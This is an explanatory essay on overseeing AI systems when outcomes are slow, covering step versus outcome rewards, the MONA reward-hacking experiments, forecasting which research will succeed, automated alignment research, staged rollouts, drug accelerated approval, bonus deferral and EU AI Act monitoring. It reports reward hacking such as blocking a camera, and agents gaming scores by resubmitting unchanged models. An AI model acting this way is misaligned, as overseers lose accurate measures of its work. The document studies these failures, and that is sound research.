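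Their result allows for a difference that grows as a power of H, which can still mean many more records. In *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, Ren and Xie (2026) calculated this difference. With only total rewards, the number of records needed for a given accuracy grows as H⁴, compared with H³ for step rewards. Doubling H, the number of steps, therefore multiplies the requirement by 16 instead of 8.

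Learning from outcomes alone can take far more records when the outcome isn't the sum of the step rewards. If a project succeeds only when all H steps are right, Ren and Xie prove that a learner may need about 2^H records. Suppose a launch needs ten correct choices, and in the recorded launches each choice was made at random between two options. On average, only one launch in 1,024 succeeds, and the records of the others don't show which choice caused the failure. With 20 choices, only about one in a million succeeds. Someone who could grade each choice separately would learn the right ones from a few launches.

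A learner that gathers new data as it goes faces a similar problem. In *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) found an efficient algorithm for many cases. But they also found a two-step task where outcome feedback requires exponentially more data as the number of relevant features grows. They showed that a learner can get stuck if it fits a reward model to the outcomes and then explores according to that model, because it may never visit the situations that would reveal the model's mistakes.

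*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), a thesis, estimates that step labels reduce the number of examples needed by a factor of n/ln n for a chain of n steps, provided the steps aren't redundant. The factor is 6.7 for 20 steps and 21.7 for 100. The thesis also reports measuring the same 6.7 in an experiment, but this is a single result on artificial chains and would need confirmation from other work.

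None of these results includes the time spent waiting for outcomes. Suppose a developer needs either 1,000 examples with step labels or 6,700 with outcome labels, and its system makes 100 decisions a day. Collecting the extra 5,700 examples takes 57 days. If each outcome takes 540 days to appear, waiting for outcomes adds much more delay than collecting the extra examples.

The step labels in this theory are also true rewards. An overseer who approves a step in advance gives only an opinion of its value, and that opinion may be systematically wrong. The theory therefore can't show that training on approval needs less data than training on outcomes to produce equally good advice.

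### Step labels that come from final answers

Developers often produce step labels automatically. In one common method, a model tries to finish the problem several times from a given step, and the step's label is the share of attempts that reach the right answer. If six of eight attempts succeed, the label is 75%.

Using that share directly as a reward can train the wrong behaviour, because a poor step from a strong position may score higher than a good step from a weak one. Jia and colleagues prove that a developer can avoid this by rewarding the *advantage*, which is how much better the step is than the model's average choice from the same position. A step that raises the chance of success from 50% to 75% gets a reward of 0.25, while one that lowers it from 95% to 90% gets −0.05.

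Labels like these help with credit assignment, but they still depend on outcomes. If the final score rewards a hack, the steps that prepare the hack get good labels. Farquhar and colleagues saw this in their loan task, where a model trained with approval based on a simulated decision learned the same hack as one trained ordinarily. An experiment that uses such labels may support process reward models without supporting human judgement made in advance.

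The method also doesn't avoid outcome delay. A company can't open the same shop eight times and wait two years to see how often it succeeds. It would have to simulate the completions, and the simulator's mistakes would carry over into the labels.

### Replacing ideal approval with a learned overseer

Farquhar and colleagues' camera task, in which a system can cheat by blocking a camera, is a small test of how much performance depends on the overseer. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) replaced the original experiment's ideal approval with two simple classifiers trained on examples of the system's behaviour. One predicted the chance that the system would go on to do the task as intended, and the other the chance of a hack. The difference between the two predictions was used as the approval.

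| Training | Reward hacking | Intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with ideal approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with the best learned overseer | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The fall from 99.9% to 11.9% is a poor estimate of how much a learned overseer reduces performance. The first two rows come from the original project's published data, where training lasted about a million steps. The run in the third row lasted 1,536 steps, about 650 times fewer. An attempt at the task can last 50 moves, so if each training step is one move, the system may have had as few as 31 complete attempts. A system with ideal approval might also have failed most of the time after so little practice. To isolate the overseer's effect, Heath would have to train both versions for the same number of steps.

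The absence of hacking is also weak evidence, because blocking the camera takes several well-chosen moves, and a system that usually fails at the simpler task is unlikely to learn them. Heath acknowledges that longer training might restore performance or bring the hacking back. Most settings had only one run, and 11.9% is the best result among the learned overseers, so it may be partly due to chance.

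The learned overseer also needed examples of the hack, which Heath could supply because everyone working on this task knows about the camera. A company worried about an unknown hack in a two-year project would have no examples to label.

### Do human judges have the feedback they need?

People also learn to judge from results. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein argued that an expert's intuition should be trusted only if the situation contains regular clues to what will happen and the expert has had enough practice with good feedback to learn them. They warned that experts' confidence is a poor guide to whether these conditions hold.

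A chess player meets both conditions, but an overseer of business strategies may meet neither, especially if each result takes two years and depends partly on luck. Process-based evaluation then gives the AI system quick feedback from an overseer who has had very little feedback on their own judgements. This problem affects judgements about a whole strategy more than judgements about details such as the rent.

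Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, tested whether people forecast better when judged on their reasoning or on their results. The experiment ran for ten months from August 2014 with 1,850 people and up to 137 questions, on subjects such as the conflict in Ukraine and the spread of Ebola. All the forecasters in the main comparison received the same training in forecasting. The researchers then randomly assigned them to be judged on accuracy, on process or on both equally.

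Half of the process score was based on habits that had correlated with accuracy over the previous three years, such as updating forecasts often and citing sources. The other half came from trained raters, about 11 per written explanation, who judged how useful the explanation was and how well it applied the training. The table shows the Brier score of each group's average forecast, on a scale from 0 to 2 where lower is better. The earlier Brier scores used a scale from 0 to 1.

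| Basis for judging forecasters | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.277 |
| Accuracy and process | 0.297 |
| Process | 0.330 |

Judging people on process gave a score 19% worse than judging them on accuracy. The difference between individual forecasters in the two groups was smaller, and on another measure of error it was not significant overall. Individuals in the two groups did about equally well on early questions, but those judged on accuracy did better later. Individuals judged on both did about as well as those judged on accuracy alone.

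Forecasters who said they followed the recommended practices were more accurate in every group. But people rewarded for good practice were less accurate than people rewarded for accuracy. Like other leading indicators, the habits typical of good forecasters may have become less informative once people earned points for them.

The process group did write more persuasive explanations. Raters changed their own forecasts 10.6% of the time after reading one, compared with 8.2% for the accuracy group. About 85% of these changes made the rater more accurate, with no difference between the groups. So judging people on process helped others learn from them, which matters when an overseer has to understand an adviser's reasons.

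These results favour outcome-based evaluation when outcomes are available. Forecasters judged on accuracy got a new score about three times a month, much more often than someone judged on two-year strategies would. Even the process group saw how each question turned out, and the researchers had used three years of past accuracy to design its score. Chang and colleagues also tested only one way of judging process, and they studied how people respond to incentives, not how a model changes when a developer trains it on approval.

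A developer can test its overseers before relying on them by having them rate 200 old proposals with the known results hidden, then comparing the ratings with what happened. If the true correlation between ratings and results is 0.2, this test has about an 80% chance of detecting it. The overseers must not recognise the companies, and the proposals should include some that the companies rejected, though nobody knows how those would have turned out. Overseers whose ratings fail this test on familiar kinds of strategy are unlikely to do better on the unfamiliar ones that an AI system might propose.

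## Can research directions be judged before their results arrive?

Decisions within a single research project get feedback after very different delays, which makes a project useful for comparing advance judgement with later results. Suppose an AI system proposes a study of whether chatbots become less truthful in long conversations, then writes the code and runs the experiment. A bug may crash the program within minutes, and the experiment may finish overnight. A design flaw, such as a test that measures politeness instead of truthfulness, may go unnoticed until another researcher examines the work months later. It may take years to learn whether the question was worth asking, because that depends on what people do with the answer.

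A developer can use same-day results to train a system to write working research code. To train it to choose good research questions, the developer has to wait for the research to produce results or rely on somebody's opinion of the proposals.

### Ideas before and after someone tries them

*The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) tested whether experts' ratings of research ideas hold up once someone carries the ideas out. The ideas came from an earlier study, in which human experts and an AI agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet proposed new ways of prompting language models. Expert reviewers who didn't know who had written each idea scored the AI's ideas higher.

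In the new study, 43 people with research experience each chose their preferred topics and received a random idea from one of them. Nineteen got a human idea and 24 got an AI idea, without knowing which. They could change details such as the dataset, but not the proposed method. They spent an average of 103 hours on the project and wrote a short paper about it. Then 58 expert reviewers, who also didn't know where the ideas came from, wrote 181 reviews of the finished projects. The table shows the average scores out of 10.

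| Measure | Human ideas, before → after | AI ideas, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 → 4.9 | 5.8 → 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 → 4.5 | 5.7 → 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 → 4.8 | 6.0 → 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 → 4.0 | 5.4 → 3.4 |

The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on all four measures. They ended up lower on all four, but with only 43 projects that final difference could be due to chance. People working on AI ideas spent fewer hours on average (94, compared with 113), though reviewers rated the two groups about equally on code quality and faithfulness to the idea.

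Reviewers of the finished projects could see whether the method worked, which reviewers of the original proposals had often assumed. They also noticed problems that the first reviewers had almost entirely overlooked, such as missing comparisons with other methods and high computing requirements. Some AI proposals had also promised more than anyone could deliver in three months. Six of them called for evaluations by people, such as native speakers of several languages, but the researchers carrying them out used automatic scoring instead. Leaving out those six projects did not change the conclusions.

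The scores before and after execution were only weakly correlated in most cases, and for excitement about the AI ideas the correlation was moderately negative. A developer who had trained a system to propose ideas that excited reviewers would therefore have had little reason to expect better projects. The sample is small and covers one kind of research, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet is now an old model. The later scores are also opinions, formed in an average of 53 minutes per review, so they don't show whether anyone found the results useful.

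### Predicting which method will win

An easier task is to predict which of two methods will score higher on a given set of benchmarks. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, collected pairs of methods from published papers, such as two ways of getting a chatbot to break its rules. They trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 older pairs and gave it a tool for finding relevant papers from before June 2024. They tested it on 1,585 pairs that each included at least one method published after that date.

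The trained system chose the better method 77% of the time. GPT-4.1 without this training was right about 51% of the time. However, the scoring was strict, because an answer counted as wrong if the model's choice changed when the two methods appeared in the opposite order.

Wen and colleagues also asked 25 experts to judge 45 harder pairs, with five experts voting on each. The majority vote was right on 22 pairs (48.9%) and the system on 29 (64.4%). Counting only the expert who turned out to be best on each topic gave 60.0%. With so few pairs, the 95% confidence interval for the system's accuracy runs from about 50% to 77%. The result is better evidence that experts find this task hard than that the system has a large advantage over them.

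On unpublished projects, the system picked the better of two methods 63.6% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. This figure is more relevant to a laboratory choosing what to try next than accuracy on published papers, which mostly describe methods that worked. Using the system to choose between two methods could save a laboratory a lot of computing time, but it wouldn't show whether either method was worth developing.

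*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) used results from public leaderboards in a similar way. Small models trained on those results matched or beat leading general models at comparing ideas. The paper suggests using such a model as a reward for AI research agents, but acknowledges that it has not yet shown how well this works. Leaderboards also cover only questions that already have a benchmark.

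### Peer review and citations as rewards

Peer review applies to a wider range of questions, but its decisions are inconsistent. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) describe two experiments at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in which two committees reviewed the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a new committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

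By these figures, each committee accepted about a quarter of the papers. Two committees that each accepted a random quarter would have disagreed on 37.5% of the decisions, so the real committees did better than chance, but not by much. About half of the variation in scores was subjective. If the other half reflected quality, even perfect predictions of quality would have a correlation of only about 0.71 with one committee's scores.

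Using AI reviewers would make feedback much faster but might introduce a systematic bias. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites evidence that AI-written reviews focus more on technical validity and less on novelty than expert reviews do. Training on such reviews could favour technically sound papers that add little.

Citations take longer, because other researchers have to read a paper, do their own work and publish it. Suppose a project takes three months, peer review takes four and a useful number of citations takes another two years. The developer gets this feedback 31 months after the system proposed the idea. Citations also depend on how famous the authors are and how many people work in the field, so they are confounded, as a company's profits are. People may also cite a paper to correct an influential mistake in it.

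### Research with a score

Two studies from the summer of 2026 show how much a quick, agreed measure of success matters. Both used agents based on Claude Opus 4.8.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, an Anthropic study, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked agents to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, sycophancy and reward hacking, in small language models. Five agents worked on each problem in parallel. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor and received a score. The agents shared their results and could continue for up to 48 hours.

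Three to five benchmarks measured each behaviour. On each benchmark, the researchers calculated how much of the possible improvement a method had achieved:

(score after training − score before) / (perfect score − score before)

The researchers combined these results using the geometric mean, which rewards improvement on every benchmark. With two benchmarks, a method that achieves half of the possible improvement on both scores 0.5. One that achieves 90% of it on the first and 10% on the second scores √(0.9 × 0.1), or 0.3. They rejected any method that significantly reduced the model's general abilities.

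For all ten behaviours, the agents' highest-scoring method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods chosen for further testing worked on larger models, up to 4.7 times the original size, and usually reduced the bad behaviour in simulated conversations.

Twenty-eight human researchers, with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety, had up to eight hours each to propose a method. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven behaviours for which people made proposals, and the agents passed the best human idea after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favoured the agents, because the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which would have scored well by luck. In a separate test, agents did no better when they started from a human idea than when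 they chose their own direction.

Chen and colleagues found that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of those, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping to get a better score by luck. None of the methods the researchers reported involved cheating.

The study shows that agents can search effectively for solutions to a problem people have already defined. People chose the ten behaviours and the benchmarks, so the agents did not have to decide which problems mattered.

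### Research without a score

Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the central questions from two unpublished NeurIPS submissions. One was about the personas language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables is receiving unfamiliar kinds of data. The agents had six days, $3,000 for model use and access to graphics processors. The original authors then reviewed the agents' papers as they would a conference submission.

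They rejected both, giving them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, and their first hypotheses resembled the authors' own. But they abandoned those hypotheses after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. The agent studying personas planned to explore for 42 hours and settled on an approach after five. The other agent considered six approaches and rejected them all within 14 hours. It then wrote a paper arguing that no such detector would work, a conclusion that one of the original authors called "a huge leap".

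Slow feedback did not cause these failures. The agents had access to an AI reviewer, which raised many of the same objections as the human authors and never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds. Both agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of starting again with a new approach. They also gave too much weight to a more lenient reviewing tool that had recommended accepting early drafts. Constant access to an AI reviewer may therefore not be enough to correct a poor choice of direction. The experiment also does not show how good the reviewer was, because a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate on two bad papers.

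Two questions are a very small sample. The original authors knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. The agents had to produce a paper, which may have encouraged them to write up a negative result. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tasks with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, most of the same problems appeared. They plan further tests with newer models, including Claude Opus 5.

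The same model did well in one study and badly in the other, so a lack of general ability can't fully explain the difference. But the standards also differed, since an agent in the Anthropic study could make many attempts to improve on an untrained model, while an agent in the other study had one chance to satisfy an expert.

### Carlsmith's argument about alignment research

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith classifies research by how people can check it. In "number-go-up" work, they check whether a score has improved. In "normal science", they also have to interpret experiments and decide what to test next, but new data or mathematical proof can settle many disagreements. In "conceptual research", such as philosophy or predictions about the distant future, they have to judge the work mainly by thinking and arguing about it.

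Alignment research, which aims to make AI systems do what people want, includes all three. Researchers can measure whether a training method reduces sycophancy, and they can run experiments to find out whether punishing a model for revealing bad intentions only teaches it to hide them. An overall plan for controlling systems that don't exist yet is harder to check, as is an argument that a future system will be safe. Evidence may arrive eventually, but Carlsmith counts such work as conceptual if people have to judge it before then.

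He is fairly optimistic about automating the experimental part, because people have a good record of evaluating experimental science and can test AI models quickly. Automated researchers could then improve the methods for judging conceptual work. For example, they could insert subtle errors into philosophical arguments and test whether people find more of them with AI help. They could also train a model only on data from before a set date and ask it to predict later events.

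In the LessWrong discussion of *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, one commenter objected that normal science relies heavily on conceptual thinking. The commenter had found two estimates of how long the brain takes to reabsorb certain chemical signals, about 1 millisecond and about 10 milliseconds. Repeating the experiments would probably confirm both numbers. To resolve the discrepancy, someone first had to suspect that one experiment was measuring something else, such as how quickly the chemical leaves the gap between two nerve cells.

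Carlsmith replied that his categories describe how people check an idea, not how they come up with it. Researchers can test this explanation once an AI system has suggested it. The commenter answered that researchers can check an insight the system offers, but not its claim that nothing important is missing. Carlsmith thought the same difficulty would arise in other fields, where companies would have strong reasons to solve it.

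This objection about omissions applies to choosing research directions, because an overseer may rank ten proposals correctly without realising that the best question is not among them. Carlsmith's reply gives some reason to expect progress, but companies can often discover an omission when a competitor releases a better product. Another commenter pointed out that developers can ultimately judge work on making AI more capable by measures such as revenue, and can recover from failures there more easily than from a failure of alignment. Carlsmith broadly agreed, and thought it quite possible that alignment research is inherently harder to automate.

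A third commenter preferred a scale from easy to hard to verify over the three categories. Carlsmith agreed that ease of verification is what matters in the end, but he considered experiments and formal proof among the main reasons some work is easier to verify.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes how this could go wrong even if no AI system is trying to sabotage the research. Some alignment tasks have no clear criteria for success, and people make systematic errors when judging them. AI systems doing the research could then produce a convincing safety assessment with errors that neither people nor other AI systems notice, and a developer could release a dangerous system believing it was safe.

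### Can many cheap experiments shorten the wait?

Developers can sometimes judge a research direction before its results arrive. If the direction depends on an assumption that can be tested within a week, a failed test may save years of work. Results from earlier experiments can also help developers decide what to test. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) studied over 2,600 experimental records, each of which took an average of about 66 hours to produce on a powerful graphics processor. Giving language models knowledge drawn from such experiments improved their ranking of untried changes. In automated searches that could test only a fixed number of changes, this knowledge increased the best improvement by 15.8% when it came from the same kind of experiment and by 11.6% when it came from other kinds.

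Small experiments can also lead researchers to give up on good ideas, as Kirgis and colleagues' agents may have done. Suppose a method improves results by 0.3 standard deviations. A test with 20 cases in each group has only about a 15% chance of detecting this, and by the earlier rule it would take about 180 cases per group to raise that chance to 80%. If a researcher tries six equally good methods and drops each one that shows no detectable improvement in a single 20-case test, the chance of dropping all six is more than a third.

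Some experiments must run for a long time to be informative. Five agents can complete 150 half-hour training runs in 15 hours. If a failure appears only after an AI system has worked on a project for five days, the same agents need 150 days to test 150 methods. Chen and colleagues expect such delays to slow alignment research more than work on capabilities, where feedback is easier to get. They suggest training forecasters to pick the most promising methods before anyone runs the long experiments. Training those forecasters would require results from some of the long experiments.

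Repeating a quick experiment also can't show whether its benchmark measures the right thing or whether a fix will last. Chen and colleagues did not test whether their improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks. Agents can't improve a score for a failure that nobody has discovered. To address this, Chen and colleagues propose a model that uses what developers knew about earlier generations of AI systems to predict which new failures will appear in the next one. Nobody could check its predictions until developers had built and studied that generation.

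## How can harm be limited while outcomes are pending?

When nobody can speed up a result, a company can still limit its possible losses while it waits. It usually can't change the number of days until correction, one factor in the exposure calculation, but it can let the AI system make fewer decisions and keep the possible loss from each one small.

### A pilot with 5% of the decisions

In a *staged rollout*, a company gives a new system a small share of the decisions and increases the share as good results come in. This works well for faults that show up quickly. A one-week first stage would probably have revealed the flattery in OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o before most users received it. If outcomes are slow and each stage lasts 540 days, three stages would delay full use by more than four years, but developers often replace a model within two years.

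The company may have time for only one pilot. Suppose that with full use of an AI adviser, it would lose $50,000 a day if the advice is bad and gain $50,000 a day if it is good. A 540-day pilot at 5% of full use would limit the loss to $1.35 million, compared with $27 million for full use. But if the advice is good, the company would forgo $25.65 million by running the pilot instead.

Suppose for now that either choice shows the company on day 540 whether the advice is good, and that it can then change course at no cost. If p is the chance that the advice is good, the average results over the 540 days are:

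full use: $27 million × (2p − 1)

5% pilot: $1.35 million × (2p − 1)

Full use is better whenever the advice is more likely to be good than bad. Even if the advice has only a 30% chance of being good, the pilot can be better than ignoring the system. The pilot loses $540,000 on average, but it has a 30% chance of revealing an adviser worth $50,000 a day. That is an expected gain of $15,000 a day, which covers the expected loss after 36 days of full use.

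### The value of waiting

Changing course is rarely free. Suppose full use means closing the department that makes these decisions now, and rebuilding it would cost $50 million if the advice turned out to be bad. The pilot keeps the department open until the company knows. Full use is then better only if:

$25.65 million × (2p − 1) > $50 million × (1 − p)

This requires p to be above about 75%. At 60%, the advice is probably good, but the pilot is still better by about $14.9 million on average.

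Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, analysed the choice of whether to develop land that can't be restored afterwards. Even for someone who doesn't mind taking risks, leaving the land alone has an extra value if people may later learn how much it is worth preserved. The OECD describes this *quasi-option value* as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. It depends on uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn.

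Waiting is the wrong choice when one of these conditions is missing or the delay does too much harm. In the example, a company that is 80% sure of the advice loses about $5.4 million on average by choosing the pilot. A company has less reason to wait if it can undo everything cheaply, and it gains nothing from a pilot too small to reveal anything. Waiting can also do irreversible harm. For example, a patient with a fatal illness may die before a four-year drug trial produces results.

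### Caps, reversible options and records

The assumption that the company knows the answer on day 540 was optimistic. If each result takes 540 days, only the first day's results have arrived by then. If the company makes 1,000 decisions a day and the pilot handles 5% of them, the pilot has made 27,000 decisions by day 540, and the company has seen the results of about 50.

Capping the number of decisions can make the pilot both cheaper and faster. Suppose bad advice costs an average of $50 per decision, and individual results have a standard deviation of $1,000. By the earlier rule for trials, the company needs about 6,400 decisions by the AI system and another 6,400 by its usual method. It could split its decisions equally between the two for 13 days, then stop using the system. The expected loss from bad advice would be about $320,000, and all the results would be in by about day 553. If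 the system handled only 5% of decisions each day, it would take 128 days to reach 6,400, and the last results would arrive on day 668.

A short pilot is limited because it tests the system under one set of conditions. If the AI system's errors during those 13 days have a pairwise correlation of 0.01, its 6,400 decisions provide about as much information as 98 independent ones. Spreading the decisions over different shops and seasons helps, though covering more seasons means waiting longer.

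Choosing reversible options reduces the loss when a decision turns out badly. Suppose an expansion has a 20% chance of failing, and getting out of a building the company had bought would then cost $400,000. The expected cost of getting out is $80,000, so it is worth paying up to that much more for a lease the company can cancel for free. An overseer can make this comparison before knowing whether the expansion will succeed.

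Companies can also divide decisions among independently developed advisers. Suppose each of four advisers has a 50% chance of being bad. Giving each a quarter of the decisions leaves the average result unchanged, but it cuts the chance of losing the full $27 million from 50% to about 6%. It also raises the chance of finding at least one good adviser from 50% to about 94%. These figures assume the advisers' errors are independent, but models from different companies may share training data and mistakes.

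Finally, a company that keeps records can act on old decisions when a bad result arrives. For each decision, it can store the model version, the information the model received, the options the model considered, its forecast, and what people did. If a certain kind of discount turns out to drive customers away, the company can find every such discount still running and end it. If the developer has kept the old model's weights, investigators can rerun the original question with one detail changed and see whether the advice changes.

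### Drugs approved before the final results

The United States has used a form of staged commitment for medicines since 1992. Under *accelerated approval*, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets a company sell a drug for a serious condition if an early measure, such as a laboratory test, indicates that a benefit is reasonably likely. The company must then run a *confirmatory trial* to verify the benefit.

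*US Food and Drug Administration Accelerated Approval Program for Nononcology Drug Indications* examined 57 uses outside cancer approved between 1992 and 2018 and estimated that the accelerated approval programme had brought approval forward by about 4.5 years. Three-quarters of these uses later received regular approval. But one in five confirmatory trials failed to meet the FDA's requirements, and the agency took 136 months to withdraw one use for lack of evidence. Warnings about serious new risks often followed approval.

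Confirmation often comes late. According to *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs*, nearly half of the uses that received accelerated approval between 1992 and 2020 had no completed confirmatory trial. Many of those approvals may have been recent. *Analysis of FDA's Accelerated Approval Program Performance December 1992–December 2021* found 107 approvals still awaiting confirmation at the end of 2021, and 77 of those drugs had been on sale for less than 3.2 years, the median time to confirmation. It counted 22 of the other 30 as on time, but 12 of them only because their deadlines had changed.

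Even a completed trial may not show whether a drug improves an outcome such as survival. *Spending by the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services* covers 38 drugs approved between 2012 and 2017. For 61% of them, every confirmatory trial used another surrogate measure, instead of such an outcome, as its main test of whether the drug worked.

*Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* found that companies finished confirmatory trials sooner when they had started them before accelerated approval. Companies may start early with their most promising drugs, so the early start may not explain the whole difference. Starting slow tests before an AI system is in full use is still a sensible precaution, because a company has less reason to finish them once it is earning money from that use. A stricter rule would automatically return the system to its pilot share if the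 results did not arrive by a set date.

A drug also stays the same during testing. The median deadline for completing all of a drug's confirmatory trials was 49 months, longer than most AI models stay in service.

### Bonuses that bankers can lose

Banks have a similar problem with pay, because a risky loan can earn someone a bonus years before the loan fails. Regulators therefore require banks to defer part of large bonuses, so that the banks can cancel the deferred part if something goes wrong. *Clawback* lets a bank demand the return of money it has already paid.

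The Prudential Regulation Authority's *PS21/25* (2025), issued jointly with Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, cut the minimum bonus deferral for the most senior bankers from seven years to four. The Bank of England's *PRA and FCA announce changes to banker bonuses for 2025* adds that bankers had previously faced a further retention period of 6 to 12 months. The regulators found that about 70% of bad outcomes were discovered within four years of the decision, but fewer than half within three.

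Under the new rules, a bank must defer 40% of a bonus up to £660,000 and 60% of anything above that. For a £1 million bonus, this comes to £468,000. If the bank pays it in four equal yearly instalments, only £117,000 is left after three years, when more than half of the bad outcomes have yet to appear. The Prudential Regulation Authority accepts that more problems may emerge after deferral ends. It relies on clawback, on banks freezing payments during investigations and on other rules that hold senior managers responsible. Its figures on when people discovered bad outcomes don't show whether deferred pay made bankers more careful.

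Deferred pay has no direct counterpart for an AI model. A banker whose bonus is deferred for four years has a reason to be careful today, but a model has no salary to lose and may no longer be in use by then. A developer can lower the reward for an old decision, but that changes only the models it trains afterwards. The financial penalty has to apply to the people and companies responsible for the model.

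A customer could, for example, hold back 40% of the developer's fee until the results are known. This would give the developer a reason to care about slow outcomes, but they would need to agree on how to tell whether the advice caused a loss. Comparing results across many customers with a randomised holdout would be fairer than judging each customer's profit separately. Withdrawing approval is easier to carry over from medicine to AI, because a regulator or customer can end the use of a model without punishing it.

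### Article 72 of the AI Act

The current text of the EU's AI Act (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 72*) requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor them after release. Providers must actively and systematically collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's lifetime, and use it to check whether the system still meets the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The monitoring must be proportionate to the risks.

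The European Union's main rules for high-risk AI do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them from August 2026 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The rules are now due to apply on 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in listed fields, which the National Law Review says include employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. They are due to apply on 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

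The Omnibus did not postpone the chapter containing Article 72, which sets out the monitoring duty. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* therefore treats the duty as applicable to AI in certain regulated products since 2 August 2026. But the Omnibus did postpone the rules that classify a system as high-risk and the requirements that the monitoring has to check. Until those apply, the duty probably has little practical effect.

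The rules cover systems on the market before the new dates only if their design changes significantly afterwards, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The European Union also dropped its plan for a binding monitoring template, and the European Commission must instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027.

### Slow effects and visible incidents

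A separate duty to report *serious incidents* mainly targets visible harm. The law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up version of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), gives the definition. It covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights law, and serious harm to property or the environment. The harm can be indirect, so a slow effect could qualify, but someone first has to notice it and connect it to the system.

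Article 72 could also cover later outcomes, depending on how providers describe their products. The Act defines performance as a system's ability to achieve its intended purpose, which the provider specifies. The provider of a hiring system meant to select people who will do the job well has reason to collect their appraisals a year later, but if the system is meant only to match applications to a job description, the provider can check its performance the same day.

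A provider that wants data on later outcomes depends largely on its customers to supply it. Article 72 of the EU AI Act doesn't specify how long to track outcomes or require a comparison group, and the duty to monitor a system over its lifetime may not cover results that arrive after the system is retired. The Commission could help by using its guidance to ask providers to estimate the outcome delay and plan their data collection around it.

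Much of the advice discussed so far falls outside these duties, because recommending a second furniture shop is not normally a high-risk use. The National Law Review notes that the Act's separate rules for general-purpose models were not delayed and include reporting and systemic-risk duties for the largest models. Those duties are not designed to measure whether a company's strategy worked two years later.

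### Competition and the cost of waiting

Competition can make a pilot too expensive for any one company, even when every company would be better off if they all ran one. Suppose two competitors each think the AI adviser in the first example has a 40% chance of being good, and either can change course for free after 540 days. If the advice is good and only one of them uses it fully, that company also takes $20 million in profit from the other. The table shows the first company's average result in millions of dollars.

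| First company's choice | Competitor runs a pilot | Competitor uses the adviser fully |
|---|---|---|
| 5% pilot | −0.27 | −8.27 |
| Full use | 2.60 | −5.40 |

Each company does better with full use, whatever its competitor does, so both choose it and expect to lose $5.4 million each. If both ran pilots, each would expect to lose $270,000. A rule requiring pilots would help both.

Competition between countries can also press regulators to loosen such a rule. The Prudential Regulation Authority cited closer alignment with other countries and the competitiveness of British firms among its reasons for shortening bonus deferral.

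The pressure is weaker when a company can copy a successful competitor quickly. If the advantage in the example were $10 million instead of $20 million, each company would do better to run a pilot and could learn from a competitor's full use without bearing the losses.
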